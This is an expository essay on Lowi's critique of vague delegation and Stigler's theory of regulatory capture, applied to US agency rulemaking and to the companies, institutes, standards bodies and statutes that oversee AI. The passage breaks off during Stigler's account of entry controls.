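# Interest-Group Liberalism, Broad Delegation and Regulatory Capture in AI Oversight

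## Delegation, regulatory agencies and the bodies that oversee AI

Delegation is a legislature's grant of power to an agency or a private body to decide what a law requires. Legislatures delegate because they lack the time and technical staff to settle every detail, and because facts change faster than statutes do. Critics have long feared that the firms a law regulates will end up deciding what it requires. In 1969 the political scientist Theodore Lowi argued that vague statutes let organised interests govern. Two years later the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit.

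Both charges bear on artificial intelligence (AI). Legislatures have only begun to write laws for it, and much of the oversight of the most capable systems comes from company promises, government testing bodies, standards committees and private auditors. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators also rely on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce.

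### From statute to binding rule

In the United States a binding requirement usually starts as a statute. Congress states a goal or a prohibition and names an agency to carry it out. The nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, forbids Congress to hand over legislative power without a guiding principle, but courts have accepted very loose principles. The agency then turns the broad statute into specific requirements by rulemaking, the procedure for issuing binding general rules. (In American law "rule" and "regulation" mean the same thing.)

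The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs the steps of federal rulemaking. *Rulemaking* outlines them for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must describe the proposal and its legal authority. Anyone may then send written comments. The agency must consider them and respond to the significant ones, and it publishes the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. With some exceptions, the rule cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication.

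According to the Office of the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013), agencies gather information before they publish a proposed rule through "informal conversations with people and organizations interested in the issues". They may also take up a petition from the public, or publish an advance notice asking for ideas while the proposal is still being developed. A company with a Washington office is presumably better placed for the informal conversations than someone who first hears of the proposal when it is published.

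Agencies must also send their significant rules to the White House Office of Management and Budget for review, and a recent executive order extends this requirement to independent agencies.

Once the rule is issued, people and firms that it harms can sue. A court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required step or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, which roughly means without adequate reasons. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, where they previously deferred to any reasonable reading by the agency. An agency that wants to undo a rule must generally follow the same process as for making one, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), a guide from the university's environmental and energy law programme.

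Agencies also issue guidance and reports, which set out officials' views but create no new duties for firms. Tran and colleagues collected 40 federal dockets (the public files for a proposal or a request for information) on AI from 10 agencies. They chose dockets that had led to a government response such as guidance, a white paper or a report, so commenters were not necessarily helping to shape a binding rule. The researchers set aside 10,452 of the 13,698 comments as too short to have much substance, and individuals had written about four fifths of these. Although anyone can comment, most of the long submissions come from organisations.

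### A vague mandate and a precise one

The more a statute leaves open, the more an agency decides through these procedures. Congress left nearly everything open in the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Section 5, codified as *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*, outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prevent them, but Congress did not define the phrase.

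The courts accepted this. In *FTC v. Keppel* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody needed to define the forbidden methods in advance, since new practices had to be judged as they arose. Judges still had the final say on what counted as unfair. In *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), the Court added that the Commission could forbid a practice as unfair even if it violated neither the letter nor the spirit of the antitrust laws.

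The meaning of the phrase has changed with the Commission's membership. In 2015 the commissioners announced that they would apply Section 5 through the "rule of reason", an older antitrust test that asks whether a restraint of trade is reasonable in economic terms. In 2022 the FTC replaced that policy with a broader one on a 3–1 vote, although Congress had not changed the phrase in between. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), complains that the criteria are still ambiguous, raise compliance costs and discourage legitimate competition. The Chamber lobbies for firms that Section 5 restrains, so its view of the costs should be discounted somewhat, but the ambiguity is hard to deny.

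The FTC's ban on most non-compete clauses, the contract terms that stop workers from joining or founding a rival business, went through every stage from vague statute to courtroom. The FTC proposed the rule in January 2023 and issued the final version in May 2024. *Federal Courts Split on the Legality of the FTC's Non-Compete Rule*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the Commission relied on Section 5 together with Section 6(g), which mentions making "rules and regulations" in a list of powers mostly concerned with investigations and reports. Employers and trade groups sued. A federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to halt the rule, and a judge in Florida halted it for a single plaintiff. A Texas court then set it aside nationwide, two weeks before its effective date of September 4, 2024, on the grounds that the Commission had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily.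 The commissioners dropped their appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule, which had never taken effect, in February 2026.

The notice that removed it, the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), also removed two consumer-protection rules that courts had struck down because the Commission skipped required steps. The Commission had issued new requirements for subscription sellers without first issuing a preliminary regulatory analysis, and a rule on car dealers' prices and add-ons without an advance notice. Industry groups brought both cases. Because the courts had already struck down all three rules, the Commission could remove them without public comment.

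For truck weight, by contrast, Congress wrote the limits into the statute itself. The section of the U.S. Code called *Vehicle weight limitations* sets them at 20,000 pounds on a single axle, 34,000 on a tandem axle and 80,000 for a combination of five or more axles. A state that bars trucks of those weights from the Interstate highways loses half of one of its yearly shares of federal highway money. The limits date from 1974, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Questions and Answers About Vehicle Size and Weight*. No official has to decide what "80,000 pounds" means, and a driver with a scale can check whether the truck complies.

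Even the federal weight limits for trucks do not apply uniformly. A "bridge formula" can lower a truck's limit according to the number and spacing of its axles, and some states keep higher limits that predate the federal ones. The FHWA's *Commercial Vehicle Size and Weight Program* mentions further exemptions for particular states, routes, vehicles and operations. Precise limits therefore still leave room for bargaining, but anyone who wants an exemption from a number in a statute has to win it from the legislature, and the result appears in the text of the law.

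### Pluralism

Whether bargaining over the content of a law counts as a defect depends on one's theory of democracy. Pluralism is the theory that public policy results from bargaining among organised groups, and may properly do so. Its factual claim is that a varied society contains many groups with different resources (votes, money, knowledge, access to officials), so no single group wins on every issue. Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), is the classic statement of this claim. Pluralism's moral claim is that a government which responds to the balance among groups is more or less responding to the people. *Enlarging the Administrative Polity*, a history in the Vanderbilt Law Review, traces how widely American intellectuals shared this confidence after the Second World War. They thought that interest groups could represent everyone, and that judges, who belonged to the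 least pluralist branch of government, should mostly leave the agencies alone. By the early 1960s opinion had turned, and critics described the groups as unrepresentative and corrupting to politics. At the end of that decade, Lowi attacked what he called interest-group liberalism, the doctrine that government should share its authority with every organised interest a policy affects.

### Five kinds of AI oversight

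AI oversight gives organised interests many places to bargain, and most of them lie outside the path from statute to agency to court.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something no statute requires, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The company writes it, sometimes after talks with officials. No regulator can enforce the promise itself, but a company that falsely claims to be keeping one may be charged with deception, since Section 5 also forbids deceptive practices.

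An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, design its tests, but such institutes generally need a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model and usually have no power to license or penalise anyone.

Technical standards describe in detail how to meet a requirement set by a law or a customer, such as managing risk or keeping records. Expert committees write them, and many of the experts work for companies whose products the standards affect. A standard is not binding by itself, but a statute can give it some legal force. Under European Union law, if a firm follows a harmonised standard, its product is legally presumed to comply with the law.

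Private auditors and other third-party evaluators test a company's models or audit its safety practices. Their contract with the company typically sets out what they may see and publish, and they cannot order changes. A more ambitious version is the self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a public supervisor.

Legislatures pass AI statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, and public authorities can enforce them with fines, but others may supply the details. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, requires the largest of them to write, publish and follow their own safety plans.

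| Kind of oversight | Who writes the content | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company, sometimes after talks with officials | Nobody directly; consumer-protection agencies may act against false claims |
| AI safety institutes | Institute staff, who depend on companies for early access to models | Usually nobody |
| Technical standards | Expert committees with many members from industry | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives the standard force |
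| Private auditors | The auditor and the company, by contract | The parties to the contract; a public supervisor where a statute creates one |
| Statutes | The legislature, and whoever it lets fill in the details | Regulators, public prosecutors and courts |

Few of the safeguards in American rulemaking automatically apply outside it. Standards bodies run their own consultations, but a company that rewrites its own promise usually has no duty to publish a draft, answer comments or defend the change in court.

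### Influence and harm

Companies take part in all of these arrangements, but their presence alone does not prove capture. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Showing capture requires evidence that companies influenced the outcome and that their influence harmed the public, two claims that people often conflate.

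Companies have influenced a rule if its text would have been different without them. Studies of American rulemaking have reached different conclusions about how much influence business has. Early studies, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, found little sign that business had disproportionate influence through comments. Later work by Susan Yackee and others, with more data, found that it did. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will survive a lawsuit. A company's name in the preamble to a rule is therefore weak evidence that the company influenced the text.

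Showing that influence harmed the public also requires a standard for what good oversight would have looked like. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. In the car dealers' case, the dealers clearly had influence, since their associations sued and the rule was struck down. Whether the public lost depends on how much the rule would have saved car buyers and on the value of holding agencies to their own procedures.

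The same difficulty arises with AI. A developer might persuade a standards committee to raise the score at which a model counts as dangerous. The old threshold may have wrongly flagged harmless systems, in which case the developer helped the public. Or the developer may have wanted its next product to stay below the threshold. The minutes of the meeting could be the same in both cases, and an outsider could tell the cases apart only by knowing what the threshold should have been.

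## Lowi's argument against vague statutes and for clear legal rules

Lowi (1967), in *The Public Philosophy*, begins with the size of American government. The country had fewer than 0.5 federal officials per thousand citizens in 1800, 2.7 in 1900, 7 in 1940, and 13 in 1962, excluding the armed forces. While the government was small, almost every proposed policy set off an argument about whether government should act in that field at all. The advocates of active government won that argument around 1937, when the Supreme Court began to uphold the economic laws of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Depression.

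Lowi was a liberal and did not want to reverse the result. He complained that the winners had no settled idea of how officials should use their new powers. Officials shared these powers with whichever organised groups cared most about a programme, and a body of theory, which Lowi called interest-group liberalism, grew up to justify the practice. He expanded the article into a book, *The End of Liberalism* (1969). The second edition, published in 1979, added the idea of a "Second Republic", as *Liberalism and Juridical Democracy, or What's Interesting About Interest Group Liberalism* (1990) points out. This was Lowi's name for the regime he thought had replaced the old constitutional order without anyone formally adopting it.

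Other scholars had made parts of Lowi's case before him. *Politics Beyond The End of Liberalism* (1990) lists four earlier critics, and Lowi thanks two of them, Henry Kariel and Grant McConnell, for seeing the problems with pluralism early. Lowi's contribution was to trace much of the trouble to the way Congress writes statutes.

### Why officials came to share their authority

Interest-group liberalism turns the pluralist description of politics into a programme for government. Levine's *on government versus governance, or the rule of law versus pragmatism*, a teaching summary of the 1979 edition, sets out the beliefs behind it. Supporters believe that each organised interest is easy to identify, that its leaders say what any member would say, and that people without a group will eventually form one. They also believe that nobody can know a public interest that should override what the groups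 negotiate, so the negotiated outcome is the best available definition of the public interest.

Lowi thought that most of this was false. He cited studies of trade unions and other private associations to show that leaders often differ from their members. He also argued that many people never form a group. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had partly conceded this in his theory of "countervailing power", which holds that a strong economic interest tends to produce an opposing one. Where no opposing interest appeared, Galbraith wanted the government to help create it. Lowi replied that a theory that needs the government to supply the missing groups is a plan for government and no longer describes how society works.

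Lowi also distinguished bargaining within a political party from bargaining within a government programme. In a party, groups trade support, and voters then accept or reject the party. When a statute gives groups a role in a programme, they share in the state's power to compel, and voters have no comparable way to remove them.

Politicians had their own reasons to like interest-group liberalism. A legislator who lets the affected parties decide the content of a law does not have to choose between them, and can call the eventual deal a consensus. The doctrine also made the use of power less obvious, because a firm that had helped to write a rule seemed to be governing itself.

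### How a vague mandate leads to loss of public control

The process starts when Congress writes a statute that states an aim almost nobody opposes and leaves the hard choices open. Levine cites Congress's instructions to the Federal Power Commission to set "just and reasonable" rates and to the Federal Communications Commission to license broadcasters who serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Members of Congress take credit for the aim, and they can investigate the agency if it later does something unpopular.

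The agency then has to make the choices with little guidance from the statute. Its officials are unelected, so they also have to justify their authority to decide. Expertise is only a limited justification. An engineer can estimate how many people a machine will injure, but the estimate does not settle how many injuries are too many. An agreement among the groups most concerned seems to make the decision legitimate. It also has practical advantages, because the groups have information the agency lacks and are less likely to sue over a decision they have agreed to, or to attack the agency's budget because of it.

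As the bargaining is repeated, it becomes institutionalised. The agency sets up an advisory committee, adopts standards that an industry has already written, or lets local members of the affected group administer the programme. Officials and private groups then share public authority, and it is hard to tell who made a given decision.

When an agency shares authority with an organisation and treats it as the voice of its field, that organisation gains a privileged position over its rivals, and its members find it harder to leave or to challenge their leaders. The resulting policy can harm people who had no say in it. Time's *Perils of Pluralism*, a review of the first edition, recounts Lowi's example of the Federal Housing Administration. Real estate interests gained control of the agency, which made mortgages available to white families moving to the suburbs but not to the poor in the cities.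 Liberals had created and supported the agency, and Lowi called the result apartheid.

Finally, the public and its elected representatives lose control of the programme. The agency, its clients and friendly members of a congressional committee defend it together. Discussion narrows to technical questions about how the programme runs, which insiders can follow, and hardly anyone asks whether it should exist. Lowi saw New York City as a warning. The political scientists Wallace Sayre and Herbert Kaufman had described "islands of functional power" there, each made up of administrators and their satellite groups and each resisting outsiders. Lowi called the overall effect "the atrophy of institutions of popular control", a phrase that James Q. Wilson, who disagreed with Lowi's remedy, quotes in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (1990).

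In Lowi's account, officials give authority to the industry, often because they sincerely believe that sharing it is democratic. No one has to take a bribe, and the industry does not have to seize anything. Lowi starts from the government's willingness to hand over authority, whereas Stigler's later theory starts from an industry's demand for regulation.

The weak point in Lowi's argument is the step from vagueness to bargaining. A vague statute allows an agency to bargain with its clients but does not force it to. For example, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a broader policy on unfair competition in 2022, and the business lobby complained. So vagueness alone does not show that a regulated industry is setting policy. One also has to find out how the agency interpreted the statute.

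### From named abuses to broad goals

Lowi thought some delegation was acceptable. His example of the better kind is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created a federal commission to regulate the railroads. Congress had a fairly exact idea of what the railroads were doing wrong and wrote much of it into the Act, which forbade special rates and secret rebates for favoured shippers. Under substantially similar conditions, a railroad could not charge more for a short haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. The Act also banned pooling, in which competing lines divided up traffic or revenue, and required railroads to publish their rates. Congress took the Act's loosest phrase, that charges must be "reasonable and just", from a long line of court decisions about carriers.

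Lowi argued that over the following decades Congress moved from the concrete to the abstract. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 was an early step because it banned unfair competition without defining it, though a companion law, the Clayton Act, did name several practices. The statutes of the 1930s went further. The 1887 Act had mostly prohibited certain conduct by railroads, but these later statutes often required an agency to promote a desirable condition, such as stable prices or orderly markets. It is harder to judge whether a market is orderly enough than whether a firm has paid a rebate, which the firm itself can usually tell.

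The second edition extended Lowi's argument to the 1970s, including the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers most private workplaces. Congress could not list every hazard, so it gave the Secretary of Labor power to set standards. For the first two years, it also told him to turn existing "national consensus standards" into federal rules without the usual notice and comment. Private standards bodies had written these as voluntary advice, with much help from industry. In Levine's summary, Lowi worried that consensus standards may be too lax or may simply shut out competitors. Some made little sense as law, and in 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration revoked hundreds of them.

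The history does not fit Lowi's argument perfectly. His model statute created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which later became a standard example of an agency too close to its industry. Congress had given the commission much broader powers in the meantime, above all in 1920, so a defender of Lowi can blame the later laws. But by the end of the 1890s the courts had already left the rule on short and long hauls with little force, which suggests that a concrete statute needs judges willing to enforce it. Congress also remained able to write exact rules, as the truck weight limits of 1974 show.

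### Bargaining over a rule and bargaining over each decision

Lowi expected organised groups to bargain under any system, but he cared whether they bargained over a general rule that would apply to everyone or over each decision as it came up.

Suppose a statute let highway officials admit any truck of "reasonable" weight. A large haulier would ask to run its 90,000-pound trucks on one route, and later on another. Each request would look small. The haulier would get to know the officials, and they would come to depend on its data about road wear. A small competitor might never hear about the permissions, and a motorist worried about bridges would have to contest them one at a time. After ten years, the officials would have made hundreds of decisions without producing a rule that anyone could look up.

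Suppose instead that the officials had to propose a single limit for all trucks. The large haulier would still lobby, perhaps harder, since more would depend on the result. But competing hauliers, the railways and motorists would all know when and where to object. Once the limit was in force, an official could cite it as grounds for refusing an exception.

That last advantage mattered a great deal to Lowi. He thought wide discretion often weakened an agency, because an official who faces a determined firm without a rule has only his own judgement to set against the firm's lawyers. Bargaining over a rule also produces a text, which a legislature can replace if it dislikes it.

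Later critics stressed that clear rules fit some cases badly. A speed limit that suits most roads will be too strict for some and too loose for others, while case-by-case decisions can account for the differences. Levine reports that, according to Lowi, interest-group liberals disliked inflexible statutes for cutting negotiation short or raising the stakes too high.

### Farm policy as a system of private government

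Lowi's favourite example was agriculture, which he had written about in a 1964 magazine article, "How the Farmers Get What They Want". According to Time, he held that blocs of farmers, not the federal government, determined the Department of Agriculture's policies.

Some of these arrangements began before the New Deal. In 1914 Congress began to help pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods. State and local sources paid the rest, and in many places farmers formed a "farm bureau" to sponsor the local agent. After the First World War these bureaus joined together in the American Farm Bureau Federation, which became the most powerful farm lobby in the country. Public money had helped to organise a group that later lobbied the government for more funding.

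The Depression brought a much larger programme. Farm prices had collapsed, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 was meant to raise them by paying farmers to grow less. According to Levine, the department had to maintain farmers' incomes, keep prices reasonable for consumers and serve the public interest. These aims conflicted, since a higher wheat price raises farmers' incomes but makes food more expensive for consumers. Congress did supply a formula for the prices it wanted farmers to receive, but the formula left much undecided about who would plant how much.

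Farmers made many of the decisions themselves under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938, the second major version of the law. The Department of Agriculture set a national acreage for a crop and divided it among the states and counties. In each county, a committee elected by farmers from among themselves divided the local share among individual farms. The department could impose compulsory marketing quotas only if two thirds of the growers voting in a referendum approved. Consumers and other taxpayers could not vote in the committee elections or the referendums. In 1963, wheat growers voted down the quotas that the Kennedy administration wanted.

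Lowi counted about ten such self-governing systems in agriculture, covering prices, soil conservation, credit, rural electricity and other matters. Each had a central agency, a friendly congressional committee or subcommittee, and a network of local farmer committees that also served as the base of a national lobby. An agriculture secretary who wanted to merge two programmes had to fight all three. Lowi concluded that the boundary between public and private had nearly vanished in agriculture because private groups had taken over public authority.

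The early cotton programme shows most clearly how a group such as tenants and sharecroppers could be left out. Landowners signed the contracts to reduce their acreage and received most of the payments. Many then evicted the tenants and sharecroppers who had worked the idle land, because they had less use for them. In early 1935 lawyers in the department interpreted the cotton contract as requiring landlords to keep their existing tenants. Planters objected, and the department dropped the interpretation and dismissed several of the officials behind it. The sharecroppers had only just begun to form a union, and the local committees consisted mostly of their employers.

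This is good evidence that the process Lowi described can happen, but weaker evidence that it is typical, because Lowi picked his cases to illustrate a theory rather than sampling programmes at random. Even the farm case is open to dispute. *The Rise of the Agricultural Welfare State* (Sheingate, 2021) compares the United States with France and Japan and argues against the common view that special interests easily capture American policy. Congress ended most acreage controls for the major crops in 1996, after about sixty years, so it seems fair to call them hard to undo, but not impossible.

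Lowi thought the War on Poverty of the 1960s repeated the mistake with better intentions. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 called for the "maximum feasible participation" of the poor in local programmes but gave little guidance on what the programmes should do. Officials had to find or create organisations to represent the poor. Lowi feared this would give privileges to the leaders of the new organisations before it relieved poverty.

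### Four charges against interest-group liberalism

In the book Lowi made four charges against interest-group liberalism, which go beyond the complaint that some groups win too much. The first was that it confuses people about what democratic institutions are for. Citizens learn that the legislature makes the law, then find that it left the question open and that the real decision came out of a negotiation they could not have attended. Lowi thought this explained why government in the 1960s seemed to command less respect even though it was doing more for more people.

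Lowi's second charge was that interest-group liberalism makes government impotent, because a government that bargains over everything cannot plan. Planning means putting some aims ahead of others, and the losers must accept the loss. If every organised group has to agree, each gets something, and the result may serve no purpose. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the first edition, counted Lowi's explanation of why agencies had become "loose, not flexible, static, not stable" among the book's convincing parts.

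Lowi's third charge is that such a government cannot achieve justice, because one can call a decision just or unjust only by comparing it with a rule. Suppose two farmers with similar land are allotted different acreages. If a rule requires similar treatment for similar land, the farmer who gets less can object that the rule was broken. If a committee simply strikes the best deal it can, he can complain only that he bargained badly or that nobody consulted him. A pluralist could answer that a fair procedure is itself a kind of justice. That answer has some force when everyone affected takes part on decent terms, but Lowi had already attacked the assumption that they do.

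Lowi's last charge was that interest-group liberalism weakens democracy by favoring informal understandings over formal procedures, which outsiders can use. People without connections benefit from published proposals, recorded votes and written reasons, whereas a phone call between an official and a trade association helps only those two parties.

Lowi's charges of injustice and informality apply even when a bargain turns out well. If an agency and an industry agreed on an excellent safety standard, he would still object that nobody had authorised them to decide the matter between themselves. Someone who judges institutions only by their results will find this objection unpersuasive, or at least secondary.

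### The industry codes of 1933 to 1935

Lowi's remedy begins with a Supreme Court case about the poultry trade and the National Industrial Recovery Act. Congress passed the Act in June 1933 to stop a downward spiral of prices and wages by letting each industry adopt a "code of fair competition", a term the Act did not define. A trade association could submit a code for its industry, and the President could approve it if he found that the association was truly representative and that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small firms. He also had to find that the code would advance the Act's general aims, which ranged from higher employment to fuller use of industrial capacity. An approved code had the force of law, and each violation carried a fine of up to $500.

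The National Recovery Administration (NRA), run by Hugh Johnson, handled the draft codes. It held hearings and had advisory boards for industry, labour and consumers. But it wanted codes quickly, and the trade associations had the information and staff and wrote the first drafts. The government approved more than 500 codes in under two years. The Cotton-Textile Institute, the industry's trade association, drafted the first one, which covered cotton textiles. The code set minimum wages and a forty-hour week, and held down output by limiting how many hours a mill could run its machines. People from the institute then dominated the body that administered the code.

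Many codes also regulated prices, for instance by banning sales below cost. This drew complaints from smaller firms that survived by undercutting larger ones. In 1934 a review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that the codes were helping big companies dominate their industries. Darrow had little sympathy for the NRA, and other officials disputed his findings, but by then complaints about the codes were widespread.

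The Schechter brothers ran kosher slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. A code for the live poultry trade in and around New York set wages and hours and required "straight killing", which meant a retailer had to take chickens from a coop as they came, without picking the best. A committee chosen by trade associations and members of the industry helped administer the code. Prosecutors charged the Schechters with breaking the wage and hour rules, letting customers choose their birds and selling an unfit chicken, among other offences. A jury convicted them on many counts.

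In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes gave two main reasons. The first was that the federal power over interstate commerce did not reach the wages and sales of a local slaughterhouse. The second was that Congress had delegated too much power to the President, who could approve almost any code he thought would help an industry, under a statute that offered no real standard for judging codes. Hughes also wrote that Congress plainly could not give trade associations the power to make law for their own industries.

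Hughes distinguished the recovery codes from the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair methods of competition." That phrase was also broad, but the Commission had to bring a complaint, hold a hearing and make findings on evidence, and a court could review the result. The recovery codes required no such procedure. Justice Benjamin Cardozo had been the only dissenter a few months earlier, when the Court struck down another part of the same Act in *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, but this time he agreed with his colleagues and called the scheme delegation running riot.

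Lowi called the NRA the most extreme instance of handing sovereignty to groups. It is a vivid example but an awkward precedent, because the statute was vague and also let private associations write the law. A judge can reject that combination and still accept a vague grant of power to a public agency, as courts have mostly done since 1935.

### Juridical democracy

Lowi called his alternative juridical democracy. It would limit federal action to matters on which Congress can write "a clear and authoritative rule of law, enacted democratically and implemented absolutely", in Lowi's words as quoted in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy*.

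Lowi's best-known proposal is a return to *Schechter*. *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* reports that Lowi wanted the Supreme Court to strike down every grant of power to an agency that lacked clear standards for carrying it out. Congress could then no longer take credit for a goal and leave the choices to somebody else. There would be no programme until Congress agreed on a standard. Lowi also wanted presidents to veto vague bills, which would not depend on the judges. Critics have said that this demands more foresight and agreement than any legislature has, and Wilson was among those who objected.

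Lowi knew that some discretion would survive even a strict Court, so he asked agencies to make general rules early and often. In the 1960s many of them still preferred to develop policy case by case. Lowi cited Judge Henry Friendly, who had complained in 1962 that federal agencies failed to define the standards they applied. An agency that announces a rule early gives up some freedom, but firms can plan around the rule and outsiders can challenge it. Officials who lack a mandate to decide cases also lack one to write general rules, but Lowi's answer, according to Levine, is that Congress can overrule a clearly stated rule it dislikes. Legislators can hardly correct a policy that exists only in scattered individual decisions.

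American agencies turned to rulemaking on a large scale in the 1970s, partly because Congress told them to. This gives a rough test of Lowi's advice, and the results are mixed. Rules became easier to find and to challenge, but organised groups learned to use the new procedure and hired people to read the Federal Register, supply evidence and bring appeals. Lowi had hoped to push group bargaining out of the agencies and back into Congress, but much of it moved from individual cases to rulemaking.

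The next part was codification, in which agencies and legislatures would periodically gather the law on a subject and "systematize, digest, and simplify" it, as Levine quotes from the 1979 edition. An agency's early decisions would be provisional. After some years, lawmakers would review them and put the principles that had worked into the statute. Codification therefore softens the demand for clarity a little, because Congress would not have to foresee everything at the start as long as it later added what the agency had learned.

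Lowi also wanted statutes to expire, and in 1967 he suggested a limit of five to ten years on each new programme. He called the limit Jeffersonian, after Thomas Jefferson's view that no generation should bind the next. An expiry date makes it harder for a programme to become entrenched, because its supporters must assemble a majority to keep it, whereas ordinarily its opponents must assemble one to end it. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, and more than thirty states followed within a few years. Legislatures mostly used these laws to abolish minor boards, and large agencies almost always survived. Well-organised clients can usually secure the votes to renew a programme, so an expiry date gives the public an opportunity to object but does not guarantee that anyone will.

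From the start, reviewers found Lowi's diagnosis stronger than his remedy. Kirkus Reviews called the remedy, juridical democracy, a "tenuous notion". Twenty years later, *Politics Beyond The End of Liberalism* described the book as stimulating and still useful, but occasionally "ambiguous, ahistorical, assuming, and utopian". The remedy would require Congress to accept blame that it has learned to avoid, and Lowi never convincingly explained why its members would agree. One can reject the remedy and still accept his description of how vague laws work.

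### Lowi's pattern

The four-part test called Lowi's pattern is a reconstruction from Lowi's argument, as he never drew up a checklist himself. Its purpose is to help readers compare arrangements as different as a poultry code and a company's safety promise.

The first part of the test is whether someone exercises authority without a legal standard, a criterion that comes from Lowi's complaint about statutes. A sign of this is a law whose text would permit nearly any outcome, or the absence of any law. The second part is whether bargaining with the affected firms settled the content of the rule. Consultation alone does not qualify, because every sensible official consults people who know the subject. There should be some sign that the firms' agreement was needed, or that their draft became the rule.

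The arrangement also leaves out unorganised people. An open comment period does not fully address this, since people may have a right to speak but no practical means of using it. Finally, the arrangement is hard to undo, because the groups that benefit from it can block a change or because outsiders have no procedure for demanding one.

American cases already show that the features can come apart.

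| Arrangement | Legal standard | Who settled the content | Who was left out | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal truck weight limits | Exact figures | Congress | Nobody formally, though lobbies win exemptions | Needs a new statute |
| "Unfair methods of competition" | Undefined phrase | Commissioners and courts | Depends on the case | A new majority of commissioners can change the policy |
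| Recovery codes, 1933–1935 | "Fair competition", undefined | Trade associations, with official approval | Consumers and many small firms | Ended within two years |
| Farm acreage controls | Price formula, but conflicting goals | The department, Congress and farmers' committees | Sharecroppers, consumers | Lasted about sixty years |

Only the farm programme comes close to showing all four features, and even there Congress had supplied a partial standard. The recovery codes, which Lowi considered the extreme case, lack the last feature, permanence. Their statute was due to expire in June 1935 unless Congress renewed it, and the Court struck down the codes three weeks before that. Truck limits are also hard to change, but that difficulty protects a choice Congress made in public, so permanence without the other features is not a sign of trouble.

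The test leaves out Lowi's charge that bargaining makes planning impossible, because an outsider can rarely tell a failed plan from a sensible compromise. It also does not measure harm, since an arrangement with all four features could still leave the public safer than no oversight would, and one with none of them could still be bad policy. The test does not establish regulatory capture either, because in Lowi's account the industry may only have accepted what the government offered.

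## Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation

Political scientists noticed agencies coming to favour the firms they regulate well before economists had a theory of it. Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the Interstate Commerce Commission had lost its other allies and come to rely on the railroads for political support. In 1955 Marver Bernstein described a life cycle of regulatory agencies. Congress creates an agency in response to a public outcry, and the agency starts out eager to take on the industry. Then the public loses interest while the industry keeps up its pressure, and the ageing agency ends up protecting the firms it deals with every day.

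Both men drew on an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older, while satisfying the popular demand for supervision. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this.

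Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He therefore doubted that regulation usually begins by serving the public and deteriorates later. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them, presumably because some industries lack the political power to prevent such burdens.

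This theory reversed Stigler's earlier opinion. In the early 1960s, after studying electricity regulation with Claire Friedland, he had told colleagues that regulation mostly had little effect, because customers and capital could move elsewhere. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, where he taught, evidence from similar later research gradually changed his mind.

### What an industry wants from the state

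Stigler opened with the quotas that limited US oil imports in the 1960s, which raised prices and cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. He supposed that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, and argued that such a powerful lobby settled for the wasteful quotas because newcomers to refining would have claimed a share of any cash. He was unconvinced by the official justification, national defence, since a tariff would have protected domestic oil equally well and left the profits with the Treasury.

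A cash subsidy is the most obvious of the four benefits on Stigler's list. Domestic airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments through 1968, even when they carried no mail. But a subsidy open to any firm attracts new entrants until little remains for each, so an industry with political power will usually ask for something else.

In Stigler's theory, an industry first asks the state for control over entry. He proposed that every industry with enough power to use the state will try to keep new rivals out. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the federal airline regulator, had not let any new airline into the main long-distance market since Congress created it in 1938. In interstate trucking, where a company needed a federal certificate, the number of operating carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although the freight they hauled grew enormously. Safety or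 economies of scale might justify limits on entry in some industries, but Stigler could find no respectable argument of that kind for trucking.

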